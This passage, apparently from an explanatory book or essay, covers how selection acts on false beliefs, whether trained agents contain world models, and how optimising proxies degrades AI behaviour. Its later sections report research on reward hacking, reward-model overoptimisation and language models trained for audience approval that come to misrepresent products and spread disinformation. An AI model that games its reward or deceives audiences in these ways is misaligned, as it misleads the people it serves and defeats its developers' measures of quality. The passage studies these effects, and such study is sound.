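Even in a complete market with equally patient traders, a trader with a wrong belief can do well by luck for a long time. After 100 tosses, or a century at one toss a year, B, who believes the chance is 50 per cent, still has about an 18 per cent chance of being richer than A. A trader who believes it is 58 per cent, an error few people would notice, takes about 840 tosses to lose half her wealth relative to A. How much this matters depends on how often traders place independent bets. Someone with wrong beliefs who bets on thousands of separate events a year might be ruined quickly, but someone who bets on recessions has perhaps one useful test a decade.

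Investors might use that time to learn. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) compare Bayesians, who start with a list of hypotheses, with no-regret learners like the pricing algorithms in the last section. An investor's regret is how far her log wealth falls short of what the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have given her. If two investors start with equal wealth, the log of their wealth ratio equals the difference between their regrets. An investor therefore survives only if her regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a fixed amount.

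A trader can fail this demanding test even if she learns the truth. Suppose she estimates the chance of heads from the tosses so far. Her estimate converges on 60 per cent, but her small errors along the way lower the logarithm of her wealth relative to A's by about half the logarithm of the number of rounds. Her relative wealth therefore falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, shrinking to a tenth between round 100 and round 10,000. She eventually vanishes because A knew the true chance from the start. A Bayesian who chooses from a short list of possible chances that includes 60 per cent learns much faster and survives alongside A.

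But if the Bayesian's list contains only 55 and 70 per cent, she becomes certain of 55, and her wealth relative to A's halves about every 136 rounds. The trader who estimates from the tosses overtakes her after several hundred rounds, and the Bayesian's share of total wealth shrinks towards zero. Easley and colleagues prove that this happens however small the error in the list. It also happens if the list is right but the Bayesian makes small random errors in weighing new evidence against old.

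A change in the coin's chance of heads can ruin a Bayesian too, even if the new chance was among her hypotheses. By then she may have given that hypothesis a probability so close to zero that she needs a very long run of tosses to restore it. The investors who did best in a long stable period may therefore be among the slowest to adapt when it ends. One remedy that Easley and colleagues propose is to stop the probability of any hypothesis from falling too far.

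### Errors that protect each other

These investors learn from data, but they never question the list of hypotheses they started with. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2020), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, ask what happens if a few people do. In their model, each person fits a theory to the previous generation's results and acts on the version that fits best. Theories spread when they lead to actions with higher payoffs. A small group then adopts a theory that allows for more possibilities.

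The broader theory need not win, even though it fits the data at least as well, because competition spreads the actions that earn more, and a theory that fits better can lead to a worse action. Suppose shares return 4 per cent a year more than cash, with a variance of 0.04, and an investor believes that both figures are twice as large. To maximise growth, she divides the extra return by the variance and so puts all her wealth in shares. This is the right choice because her two errors cancel, and her wealth grows by 2 per cent a year relative to cash.

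Suppose another investor keeps the first assumption but estimates the variance from the data. She finds that it is about 0.04, so she borrows to nearly double her holding of shares. Her growth relative to cash drops to about 0.3 per cent a year. She understands shares better than the first investor but earns less, so her theory does not spread. Fudenberg and Lanzani call this kind of change a one-hypothesis mutation, and show that it can fail because people over-adjust when they correct only one of several errors.

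Errors about actions that nobody takes are even harder to remove. If every baker in a town believes that rye bread won't sell, nobody bakes it, so no sales figures contradict the belief. A broader theory cannot fit the existing data better, so nobody has a reason to act on it. The pricing programs in the last section that never tried undercutting were stuck in a similar way.

When a newcomer tries something new, her results may correct an error by showing everyone else what they have overlooked, even if she earns no more than before. Fudenberg and Lanzani infer that a closed group of similar people is more likely to keep a false belief, because people with different preferences try different things and so produce more varied evidence.

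*Misspecified beliefs and the evolution of peer pressure* (2026) describes another way for errors to cancel. People choose an action based partly on what they think is ideal and partly on what others do. If the true ideal is 10, someone who thinks it is 6 can still arrive at 10 by giving two-thirds weight to companions whose actions average 12. When such a weight exists, anyone who shares her false belief but conforms more or less than she does will earn less and cannot displace her.

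### A false model that earns more than the true one

In these cases the best a false model can do is match the true one. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) shows that a false model can do better than the true one when people's results depend on how others respond to them. One example is a two-firm market like the one in the last section, where the price was 120 minus total output and there were no costs.

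Suppose firms meet in pairs, and nearly all the owners know that each extra unit lowers the price by 1. Two such firms each make 40 units and earn 1,600. One newcomer wrongly believes that an extra unit lowers the price by only a half, so she expects to lose little by producing more. She makes 60 units, her rival's best reply is 30 units, and at the resulting price of 30 she earns 1,800.

She sees no evidence that she is wrong. On her theory, a price of 30 at a total output of 90 implies that the price would be 75 if nobody produced anything. She calculates that her best output against a rival who makes 30 units is 60, which she already makes.

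If she learned the truth, she would want to cut her output to 45. Her rival would expect this and produce more, and both would end up producing 40 units. Her false belief benefits her because it makes her high output credible, so her rival produces less. The figures below compare the two models when almost everyone else holds one of them.

| Almost all other owners hold | Profit with the true model | Profit with the false model |
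|---|---|---|
| The true model | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| The false model | 1,024 | 1,152 |

A firm with the false model earns more than its rival in both rows, so the false model can both invade and persist. Once every firm holds it, each makes 48 units and earns 1,152, well below the 1,600 each earned when all of them knew the truth. As with Schaffer's spiteful firms, selection favours an advantage over rivals and leaves the whole group poorer, although customers pay less.

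An owner gains this advantage only if she rules out the truth. If she considers the truth among other possibilities, she can learn the correct slope from the data and then earns the same as everyone else. He and Libgober also construct a false model whose believers do worse than people with the true model while they are rare but better once they are common, because they draw different conclusions when they mostly deal with each other.

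The advantage also depends on rivals being able to recognise who holds the false model. If they can't, they have no reason to give way to her in particular, and in this market she can't earn more than an owner who knows the truth. A false model also can't win when results don't depend on other people's choices. A large, anonymous stock market comes close to meeting both conditions, since nobody there gives way to an investor because of her beliefs.

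## Whether trained systems must hold a correct model of the world

The investor who overestimated both the return on shares and their variance still made the right choice, because her two errors cancelled. They would not cancel if she also had to price a bet that pays out when share prices swing widely in either direction. She would overprice it, because its value depends mainly on the variance. Each new kind of task gives a false model another chance to cause a mistake. This suggests that a system that does well at enough different tasks must have a correct model.

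The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in 1991, proposing that the world is its own best model and that a machine can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without building an internal representation. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) concede that the success of systems trained without an explicit model has largely supported him. But they prove that, under certain conditions, such systems must have learned a model anyway.

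### The good regulator theorem

The idea that competence requires a model is older than modern machine learning. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) traces it to a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which claimed that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity steady, as a thermostat does with temperature.

Conant and Ashby's theorem establishes only that some best regulator always takes the same action when the system is in the same state, as Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Conant and Ashby interpreted this fixed rule as a model of the system. But the rule may be to take the same action in every state, as a bottle cap does, and studying the cap would reveal nothing about the bottle's contents. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that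 the proof relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a more careful version. If an agent keeps a system within acceptable limits, an observer can always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. However, the theorem concerns how we may describe the agent, and another description with a simpler model may fit its behaviour just as well.

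### Recovering causes from choices

Richens and Everitt replaced good regulation with the stricter test of whether an agent still makes good decisions after its environment changes. They measure this by regret, meaning how far the agent's average result falls short of the best possible in the changed environment.

Suppose a stallholder decides each morning whether to sell umbrellas or sun hats. Umbrellas earn £100 if it rains and hats earn £100 if it stays dry, and the wrong choice earns nothing. It rains on 30 per cent of days, but on 80 per cent of the days when her barometer points to "rain". She can do well by following the barometer, whether she thinks it responds to the weather or controls it. Records of past days would not show which belief is correct, because the barometer's readings would match the weather equally well in both cases.

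The difference appears if someone jams the needle at "rain" and tells the stallholder. The chance of rain is then 30 per cent, so hats earn £70 on average and umbrellas £30. If she thinks the needle brings rain, she will sell umbrellas, with a regret of £40.

We can also work out what she has learned from her choices alone. Imagine a simulated town where the experimenter controls the weather. With probability *q* the experimenter only jams the needle, and otherwise he jams it and also makes it rain. The stallholder knows *q* but not which of these happened, so for her

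chance of rain = 0.3*q* + (1 − *q*)

This falls to 50 per cent when *q* is about 0.71. If she always chooses well, she will switch from umbrellas to hats at that point. We can calculate from the switch that the chance of rain with the needle jammed at "rain" is 1 − 0.5/0.71, or 30 per cent. If we get the same answer with the needle jammed at "fair", the needle has no effect on rain.

Richens and Everitt prove that a similar procedure recovers every causal link and probability that bears on the agent's results. Their proof makes three main assumptions:

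- The agent's decision affects its reward but not the conditions that the reward depends on. The stallholder meets this condition because selling hats does not change the weather.
- No single choice is best in every environment.
- Regret is low after every "local" change, such as fixing a variable, shifting it or adding noise to it, and after every random mixture of such changes. The agent learns what has changed but gets no chance to practise.

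The recovered causal model is exact if regret is zero, except in rare environments where the parameter values happen to mask a variable's influence. If regret is small, the errors grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing from the model. The converse also holds, because an agent with an accurate causal model can work out a low-regret choice after any of these changes. Richens and Everitt also tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, and found that it could recover the causal structure.

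Few real agents face a test this broad. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. She has to assess their risks without first experimenting on them, so she needs to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. But even she doesn't have to handle every possible change to every variable.

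### Recovering a model from long goals

In most reinforcement learning, actions change the world, so the 2024 theorem does not apply. Richens and colleagues (2025) covered this case by keeping the environment fixed and varying the agent's goals.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which state it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if it achieves each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. For example, if δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent achieves a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at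 least 45 per cent of the time.

If the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth *n*, its choices determine the probability *p* that an action in one state leads to another, with

error ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

We can recover the agent's model by giving it either-or goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 30 per cent of the time. We ask the agent either to press a red button and then have the door open at most *k* times in 100 pulls, or to press a blue button and then have it open more than *k* times. The button it presses shows which outcome it treats as more likely. When *k* is 29, "more than 29" has a 54 per cent chance, so the best agent presses blue. When *k* is 30, "at most 30" has a 55 per cent chance, so it presses red. We can infer from the switch at 30 that the door opens about 30 per cent of the time.

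An agent only half as successful as the best one would still have to switch somewhere between 28 and 32. We can therefore learn a lot about even mediocre agents from long goals. The table shows the largest possible error when the true probability is 30 per cent.

| Depth of goals | At least 90% as successful as the best agent | At least 10% as successful |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 22 points | 65 points |
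| 101 | 7 points | 20 points |
| 1,001 | 2 points | 6 points |

Rare events are an exception. If an action leads to some outcome 1 per cent of the time, the bound at depth 101 is about 1.5 percentage points even for the more successful agent, so that agent could treat the outcome as impossible and stay within the bound.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then queried them with goals of various depths. At depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average.

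However, these agents were built to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the method can extract a model from an agent that has one. It does not test the more surprising claim that an agent built without a model will acquire one.

The theorem also does not show how the agent uses the information. Richens and colleagues accept that they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, and that the agent may not plan with it. A table listing the right first move for every goal would satisfy the theorem, although nothing in the table makes predictions. In any realistic environment the table would be far too large to store, so a system that passes the test probably has a more compact way of working out what its actions do. But this inference relies on limited memory, which is not part of the proof.

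*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent cannot fully observe. It also shows that the result holds for less versatile agents, because long goals that combine only two different sub-goals are enough.

### Short-sighted and single-purpose agents

The recovery method fails for an agent that cares only about the next step. Suppose one lever opens a door 80 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent. An agent that wants the door open immediately will pull the first lever. It would do the same if the figures were 3 and 2 per cent, so its choice does not reveal the probabilities, and the agent does not need to learn them.

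Richens and colleagues prove in general that an agent can make the best choice for every one-step goal while its behaviour puts no limit on any of the probabilities. Their proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effects, so every choice is equally good whatever those effects are.

A single purpose causes a similar problem, even if it takes many steps to achieve. We learned about the door by changing the goal and watching the agent's choice change. An agent that only ever walks to the exit of a building can follow the signs, and it would behave the same way whether or not it could find any other room. Much trained behaviour is of this kind, because the designers wanted one job done well.

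### The taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a system that does one job well without a correct model. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to produce directions between junctions in Manhattan. The networks had no access to the street map, which contained 4,580 junctions and 9,846 stretches of street. They learned only from sequences that each gave a start, a destination and the turns between them.

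Vafa and colleagues trained a network on each of three sets of routes, using start and end points from taxi records. The first set contained shortest paths. The second contained shortest paths found after randomly altering the street lengths to imitate traffic. The third contained random walks. Each network gave valid directions for at least 96 per cent of new journeys. Directions from the network trained on the first set were the shortest possible 97 per cent of the time.

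Vafa and colleagues tested in two ways whether the networks had learned the map. The first test used pairs of routes that lead to the same junction and have the same destination, so the same onward routes should be possible after either. The network trained on shortest paths scored only 10 per cent. The second test used pairs of routes that lead to different junctions, where some onward route should be possible from one junction and not the other. The same network found 20 per cent of the onward routes that separate the two.

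Looking only at the next turn misses these faults. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because a column is rarely full. Nearly perfect prediction of legal moves may therefore require no model of the board, although perfect prediction in every position would require a correct one.

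Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the network trained on random walks. The map contained streets running in impossible directions, such as one labelled north-west that headed east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. Occasional slips do not explain this, because when they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the reconstruction was much closer to the real Manhattan.

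The faults made the network worse at navigating when it had to take detours. Vafa and colleagues replaced the network's choice at each turn, with a fixed probability, with a random legal turn and let it continue from there. The destination could always still be reached.

| Training routes | Score on same-junction test | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of detour per turn | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
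| Shortest paths | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with altered lengths | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The network trained on random walks handled detours far better, probably because its training data included the unusual positions they lead to. It was the same size as the network trained on altered lengths, at 1.5 billion weights, so size does not explain the difference. But it had about three times as many training routes, so the quantity of data may have contributed.

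The same contrast appeared in Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs. A network trained on championship games failed as soon as Vafa and colleagues forced unusual moves on it, while one trained on artificially generated games kept playing almost perfectly. Expert play covers a narrow range of positions, so a system trained only on expert games can fail outside that range.

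Language models available in 2024 showed a similar gap. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle that Vafa and colleagues set it, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about what could follow from each. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the result may not hold for current models.

### Planetary orbits

A network might have learned the right structure without applying it consistently. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore tested a trained network's inductive bias, which is how it generalises from a small amount of new data. For example, if the network has learned the rules of a game and we give it arbitrary labels for a few board positions, it should label any other sequence of moves that leads to one of those positions the same way.

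Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planets moving around a sun. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, that force depends on the masses and falls with the square of the distance. The transformer's force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula to fit them, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each set of solar systems they used.

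Vafa and colleagues compare the network to the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who described the shape of orbits accurately before Newton explained them. Their simulation left out the pull of the planets on each other, so each planet followed a regular path that a network could predict without Newton's law or any other account of force. The test shows that a network can predict orbits well without learning the forces behind them, but it doesn't show that the network was wrong about orbits.

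In Othello, the networks tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next and to treat different boards with the same legal moves as alike, which is what their training rewarded. Networks that did better on these tests also learned new tasks in the same domain better.

### The range of situations decides

These experiments do not contradict the theorems, because the networks did not meet the theorems' conditions. The theorem by Richens and colleagues applies only to an agent that does reasonably well at every goal in a wide range. The taxi network did well on ordinary journeys but failed when a detour put it somewhere unusual.

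The 2025 theorem implies that a network with a wrong map must fail at some goals. In a city, a turn either leads to a particular junction or it doesn't, so *p* is always 0 or 1 and the error bound is zero. An agent with some success at every long goal would therefore reveal the exact street map. The taxi networks had no such map, so there had to be goals they failed at, and detours were an easy way to find some.

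How much of the world a system has to model depends on what it has to do. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose.

A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 works in a small flat or a large hall, so its behaviour doesn't show how fast either room warms up. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) treats even this device as a minimal model of the room, although the thermostat predicts nothing. Suppose instead that the device must bring the room to 21 degrees by 7 a.m. as cheaply as possible, whatever the overnight temperature. If it starts heating at 4 a.m. when the room is at 15 degrees, we can infer that the room warms by 2 degrees an hour. A device that gets the timing right in all weather must contain that rate in some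 form.

A chess program needs a model of the game only if it cannot rely on memory alone. A program that has memorised replies to common openings plays well until its opponent departs from them. In principle, a complete table of the best move in every position would allow perfect play without representing what the moves do, because the table has to serve only one goal, winning. But there are far too many positions to list, so a program that beats strong opponents from unfamiliar positions must calculate or estimate where its moves lead. Most chess programs do this with an exact copy of the rules.

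If the rules change so that pawns can also move backwards, the table of best moves becomes useless. A program that searches using the rules needs only a small correction before it can work out new plans, but without that correction it will keep planning as if pawns could not retreat. Richens and Everitt therefore assume that the agent is told what has changed. Their theorem does not strictly cover chess, because moves affect the board, though they expect it to extend to such cases.

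### What this means for Alchian's firms

Alchian's claim that firms can do well without understanding why is most likely to hold when conditions are stable. If wages, flour prices and tastes hardly change, a bakery can prosper for decades on a routine that nobody there could justify. Selection has tested the routine under only one set of conditions, and while those conditions last, the owner needs no better model of the business than the taxi network needed of the city for ordinary journeys.

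If a single bakery had to prosper through a flour shortage, a doubling of wages and a move to another city, with no time for trial and error, its owner would need to know how each change affected her costs and sales. Selection that kept only the firms that responded well to every such change would favour owners with a correct model of these effects, or something equivalent.

Markets rarely select so strictly, because a firm may face only a few serious changes. An owner can survive three recessions without understanding them. The theorems also leave out rivals who react to an owner's beliefs. In He and Libgober's market, rivals did react this way, and a false belief raised profit.

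An industry can also adapt to changes that none of its firms understand, as in Alchian's wage example. It can do so through turnover if some firms already suit the new conditions and have time to grow. The theorems do not rule this out, because they apply to a single agent that has to do well in each environment.

Thousands of copies of one trained network lack this variety because they share the same weights. If one copy fails in a situation, the rest will usually fail too. Without retraining, they can cope with a change only if the network has already learned enough about how the world works.

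## When the test is a proxy for what people want

A system with a correct model of the world can still serve people badly. A video creator who understands viewers perfectly could use that knowledge to please them or to trick them into clicking. If clicks determine which creators grow, selection favours whichever approach earns more clicks.

### How selection moves traits that nobody measures

According to the Price equation, selection raises the average of any faithfully inherited trait that covaries positively with fitness and lowers the average of any that covaries negatively, even if nobody measures the trait. In the earlier table of video titles, plain descriptions drew 30 clicks and left 27 viewers glad they had watched, questions drew 40 clicks and left 24 glad, and vague promises drew 50 clicks and left 10 glad. Suppose the three styles start out equally common and spread in proportion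 to their clicks. The covariance of clicks and glad viewers is −56.7. Dividing this by the average of 40 clicks shows that the average number of glad viewers falls by 1.4 in the first round, from 20.3 to 18.9. If vague promises had left 40 viewers glad instead of 10, the covariance would be positive and the average would rise by 1.1.

### Two markets for arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced this effect with language models in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each round, every agent answered the same question, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

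Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, it paid nothing for errors but 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. An agent left the market if its balance fell below zero. Its replacement inherited a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents, which the same language model had rewritten with some variation.

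Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts was given the payment rules, and the agents had no memory and received no feedback. No agent could plan for its market, so any change had to come from selection or from the rewriting. To separate the two, Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition without money, in which two random agents left each round and their replacements inherited rewritten prompts from random parents. They ran each condition ten times.

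| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Across 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, since the model does arithmetic better when it writes out the steps. The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so selection did not create it. Charging for tokens favoured short answers, which were mostly wrong, so fitness covaried negatively with accuracy although no rule rewarded errors. Late prompts in the market that charged for tokens included "Silence is mandatory", while those in the market with fines included "Double-check your calculations".

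The token market had not finished adapting. An agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer, so one using the final average of 160 was still losing 60 units a round.

Accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection, apparently because rewriting tended to make prompts more elaborate. With only ten runs, that rise was not statistically significant, but rewriting may explain part of the rise to 94 per cent in the market with fines. It probably explains less than 29 points, because that market replaced only 0.74 agents a round, so its prompts were rewritten fewer times. The evidence for selection is stronger in the token market, where selection had to overcome any tendency towards more elaborate prompts.

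Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, and their market paid for answers that nobody checked. A real customer who found out that a service was wrong nine times out of ten would stop paying for it.

### Measured and unmeasured work

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem in employment. When pay depends on the parts of a job that are easy to measure, workers shift their effort away from the other parts. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this result to AI systems, using a model general enough to cover ordinary businesses such as a bakery.

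Suppose an assistant divides ten hours a week between baking, which the owner can count, and cleaning, which she can't check. The value of each activity is the square root of the hours he spends on it. The total is highest, at 4.47, when he spends five hours on each. But he cares partly about a bonus for baking, so he acts on these weights:

weight on baking = λ × bonus + (1 − λ) × true value

weight on cleaning = (1 − λ) × true value

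Here λ is the influence of the bonus, between 0 and 1. If the bonus and both true values equal 1, his weight on baking is always 1 and his weight on cleaning is 1 − λ. Because the value of each task grows with the square root of the hours spent on it, he divides his hours in proportion to the squares of the weights. When λ is 0.5, he bakes for eight hours and cleans for two, and the total value falls to 4.24. When λ is 0.9, he cleans for about six minutes and the total falls to 3.46. An owner who can't check the cleaning may therefore do better with a flat wage than with a bonus.

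Wang and Huang conclude that some distortion is inevitable whenever a test leaves out something that matters and the system responds to the test. Their proof does not establish how large the distortion will be. They accept that it is milder when work on a measured task also improves an unmeasured one. For example, a baker's assistant whose bonus depends only on the bread will still clean the oven if a dirty oven burns the bread.

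### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. People apply it both to proxies that were only ever loosely related to their purpose and to proxies that become less closely related to it under selection pressure. More selection has different effects in the two cases.

In a loose relationship, the measure contains noise. Suppose a baker's score in a contest is her skill plus her luck on the day, both following bell curves. Then

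expected skill above average = score above average × variance of skill ÷ (variance of skill + variance of luck)

If skill and luck vary equally, a baker who scores 20 points above average has skill about 10 points above average. Higher scorers are still better bakers on average, so stricter selection does not lead to worse bakers, even though those chosen are less skilled than their scores suggest.

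*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a proxy that diverges from true quality. A system can give three answers, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy is 60 per cent quality and 40 per cent some superficial feature, on which the answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. Their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer ranks first. If the system rarely gives that answer, people may not notice the problem, because the proxy ranks the two common answers correctly.

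Suppose the system starts by giving each of the first two answers 49.5 per cent of the time and the third 1 per cent of the time. Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(pressure × proxy score), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

| Pressure | Average proxy score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.551 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.593 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 0.619 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.623 | 0.84 |
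| 200 | 0.630 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.640 | 0.40 |

At low pressure, training mainly replaces the second answer with the first, so quality rises. Once the second answer has almost disappeared, the proxy score can rise further only if the third answer replaces the first.

An imperfect proxy need not behave this way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. It also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The result depends on whether the proxy overrates the behaviour that optimisation favours.

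### Over-optimised reward models

Developers often train chatbots on a learned proxy. People compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured when optimising a proxy stops helping. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used the score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models to imitate this gold model, using up to 90,000 comparisons, and then optimised a language model's answers for a smaller model's score. They did this by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, which means generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

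The gold score rose and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the language model's optimised and original behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Gao and colleagues interpret α as reflecting how loosely the proxy tracked the gold score from the start, and β as mostly reflecting how fast the two diverged. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score under best-of-*n* would peak at a *d* of 2, which takes about 147 answers, and return to its starting level at a *d* of 4, which takes about 24 million. They chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted those for up to 60,000.

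Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at about the same *d*.

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. Some methods train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4 judged quality.

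Recent work has found over-optimisation when developers score answers against a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions improved on a separate medical test until about step 240, when it scored 31.2 per cent. Its test score had fallen by step 600, while its training score kept rising to 72 per cent.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy fell almost from the start of training, from 50 to 44 to 33 per cent over three early checks, as its proxy score rose. By the end of training, 141 of its answers to 320 test questions had changed from right to wrong, and only four from wrong to right. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and more legal jargon.

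Selecting prompts, like training weights, can raise a test score without improving performance on the task people care about. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a rewritten prompt that raised the score for a model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The model had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know in advance when optimising for a proxy will start to make results worse, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a limit on how far they optimise. Gao and colleagues could predict where the gold score would peak, but only because they had that score to fit their formulas to. Developers without one can have experts check a sample of answers during training, and stop when quality falls. This doesn't help if the experts are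 fooled too, or if, as Maier and colleagues fear, the first serious failure is irreversible.

### Winning customers, votes and attention

Sellers, politicians and influencers compete for people's approval, and they can train language models to win it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles, and were told to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write the version that the majority chose.

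The table gives results for a second version of the training, called text feedback, in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Gains are percentage points above an even split against the untrained model. GPT-4o measured harm by comparing each message with its source, and the harm figures are percentages of messages before and after training.

| Task and harm | Qwen: gain | Qwen: harm | Llama: gain | Llama: harm |
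|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 5.9 | 2.3 to 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 | 5.7 to 7.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 to 6.4 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 3.0 | 26.7 to 29.9 | 4.9 | 23.0 to 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 | 1.7 to 4.8 | 2.4 | 7.8 to 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 7.5 | 1.6 to 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.0 to 1.4 |

Harm increased in nine of the ten cases. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material. In another, a post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78.

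The 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation that El and Zou report in their abstract is Qwen's increase on social media, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. Llama's disinformation there fell while its win rate rose, so success with an audience does not always require more falsehood.

Harm can also increase with little improvement in win rate. In the version without text feedback, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent, but its win rate rose by less than a tenth of a point. Some of the harm may come from the training process rather than from audiences preferring false claims. A control trained on randomly chosen messages, similar to Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition, would help to separate these causes.

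El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent). The criterion was which pitch made them more likely to buy. They did not use the products, so the test does not show whether the pitches led them to better purchases.

### When buyers cannot judge quality

Alchian's criterion, realised profit, is also a proxy. It tracks what customers want only as far as they can judge what they are buying. Suppose a loaf costs £1.80 to make in a dirty kitchen and £2.00 in a clean one, and customers can't tell the loaves apart. If competition brings the price down to £1.90, the clean bakery closes. A dirty kitchen raises profit in the same way as a better oven, because both lower costs without losing customers.

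Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, examine an extreme case of this problem, in which buyers can't judge the machines that make everything. Each machine runs on electricity, lasts for one round and can produce consumer goods or new machines. Its software sets how many copies of itself the machine makes before it makes any goods. People decide how much electricity each machine gets, but they can't change the software.

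For example, suppose a machine with *e* units of electricity produces 4*e*/(1 + *e*) units of output, and the economy has 100 units of electricity. With 100 machines, each produces two units, one to replace itself and one for people. People then get 100 units, the most they can get. With 300 machines, each gets a third of a unit of electricity and produces only enough to replace itself, so people get nothing.

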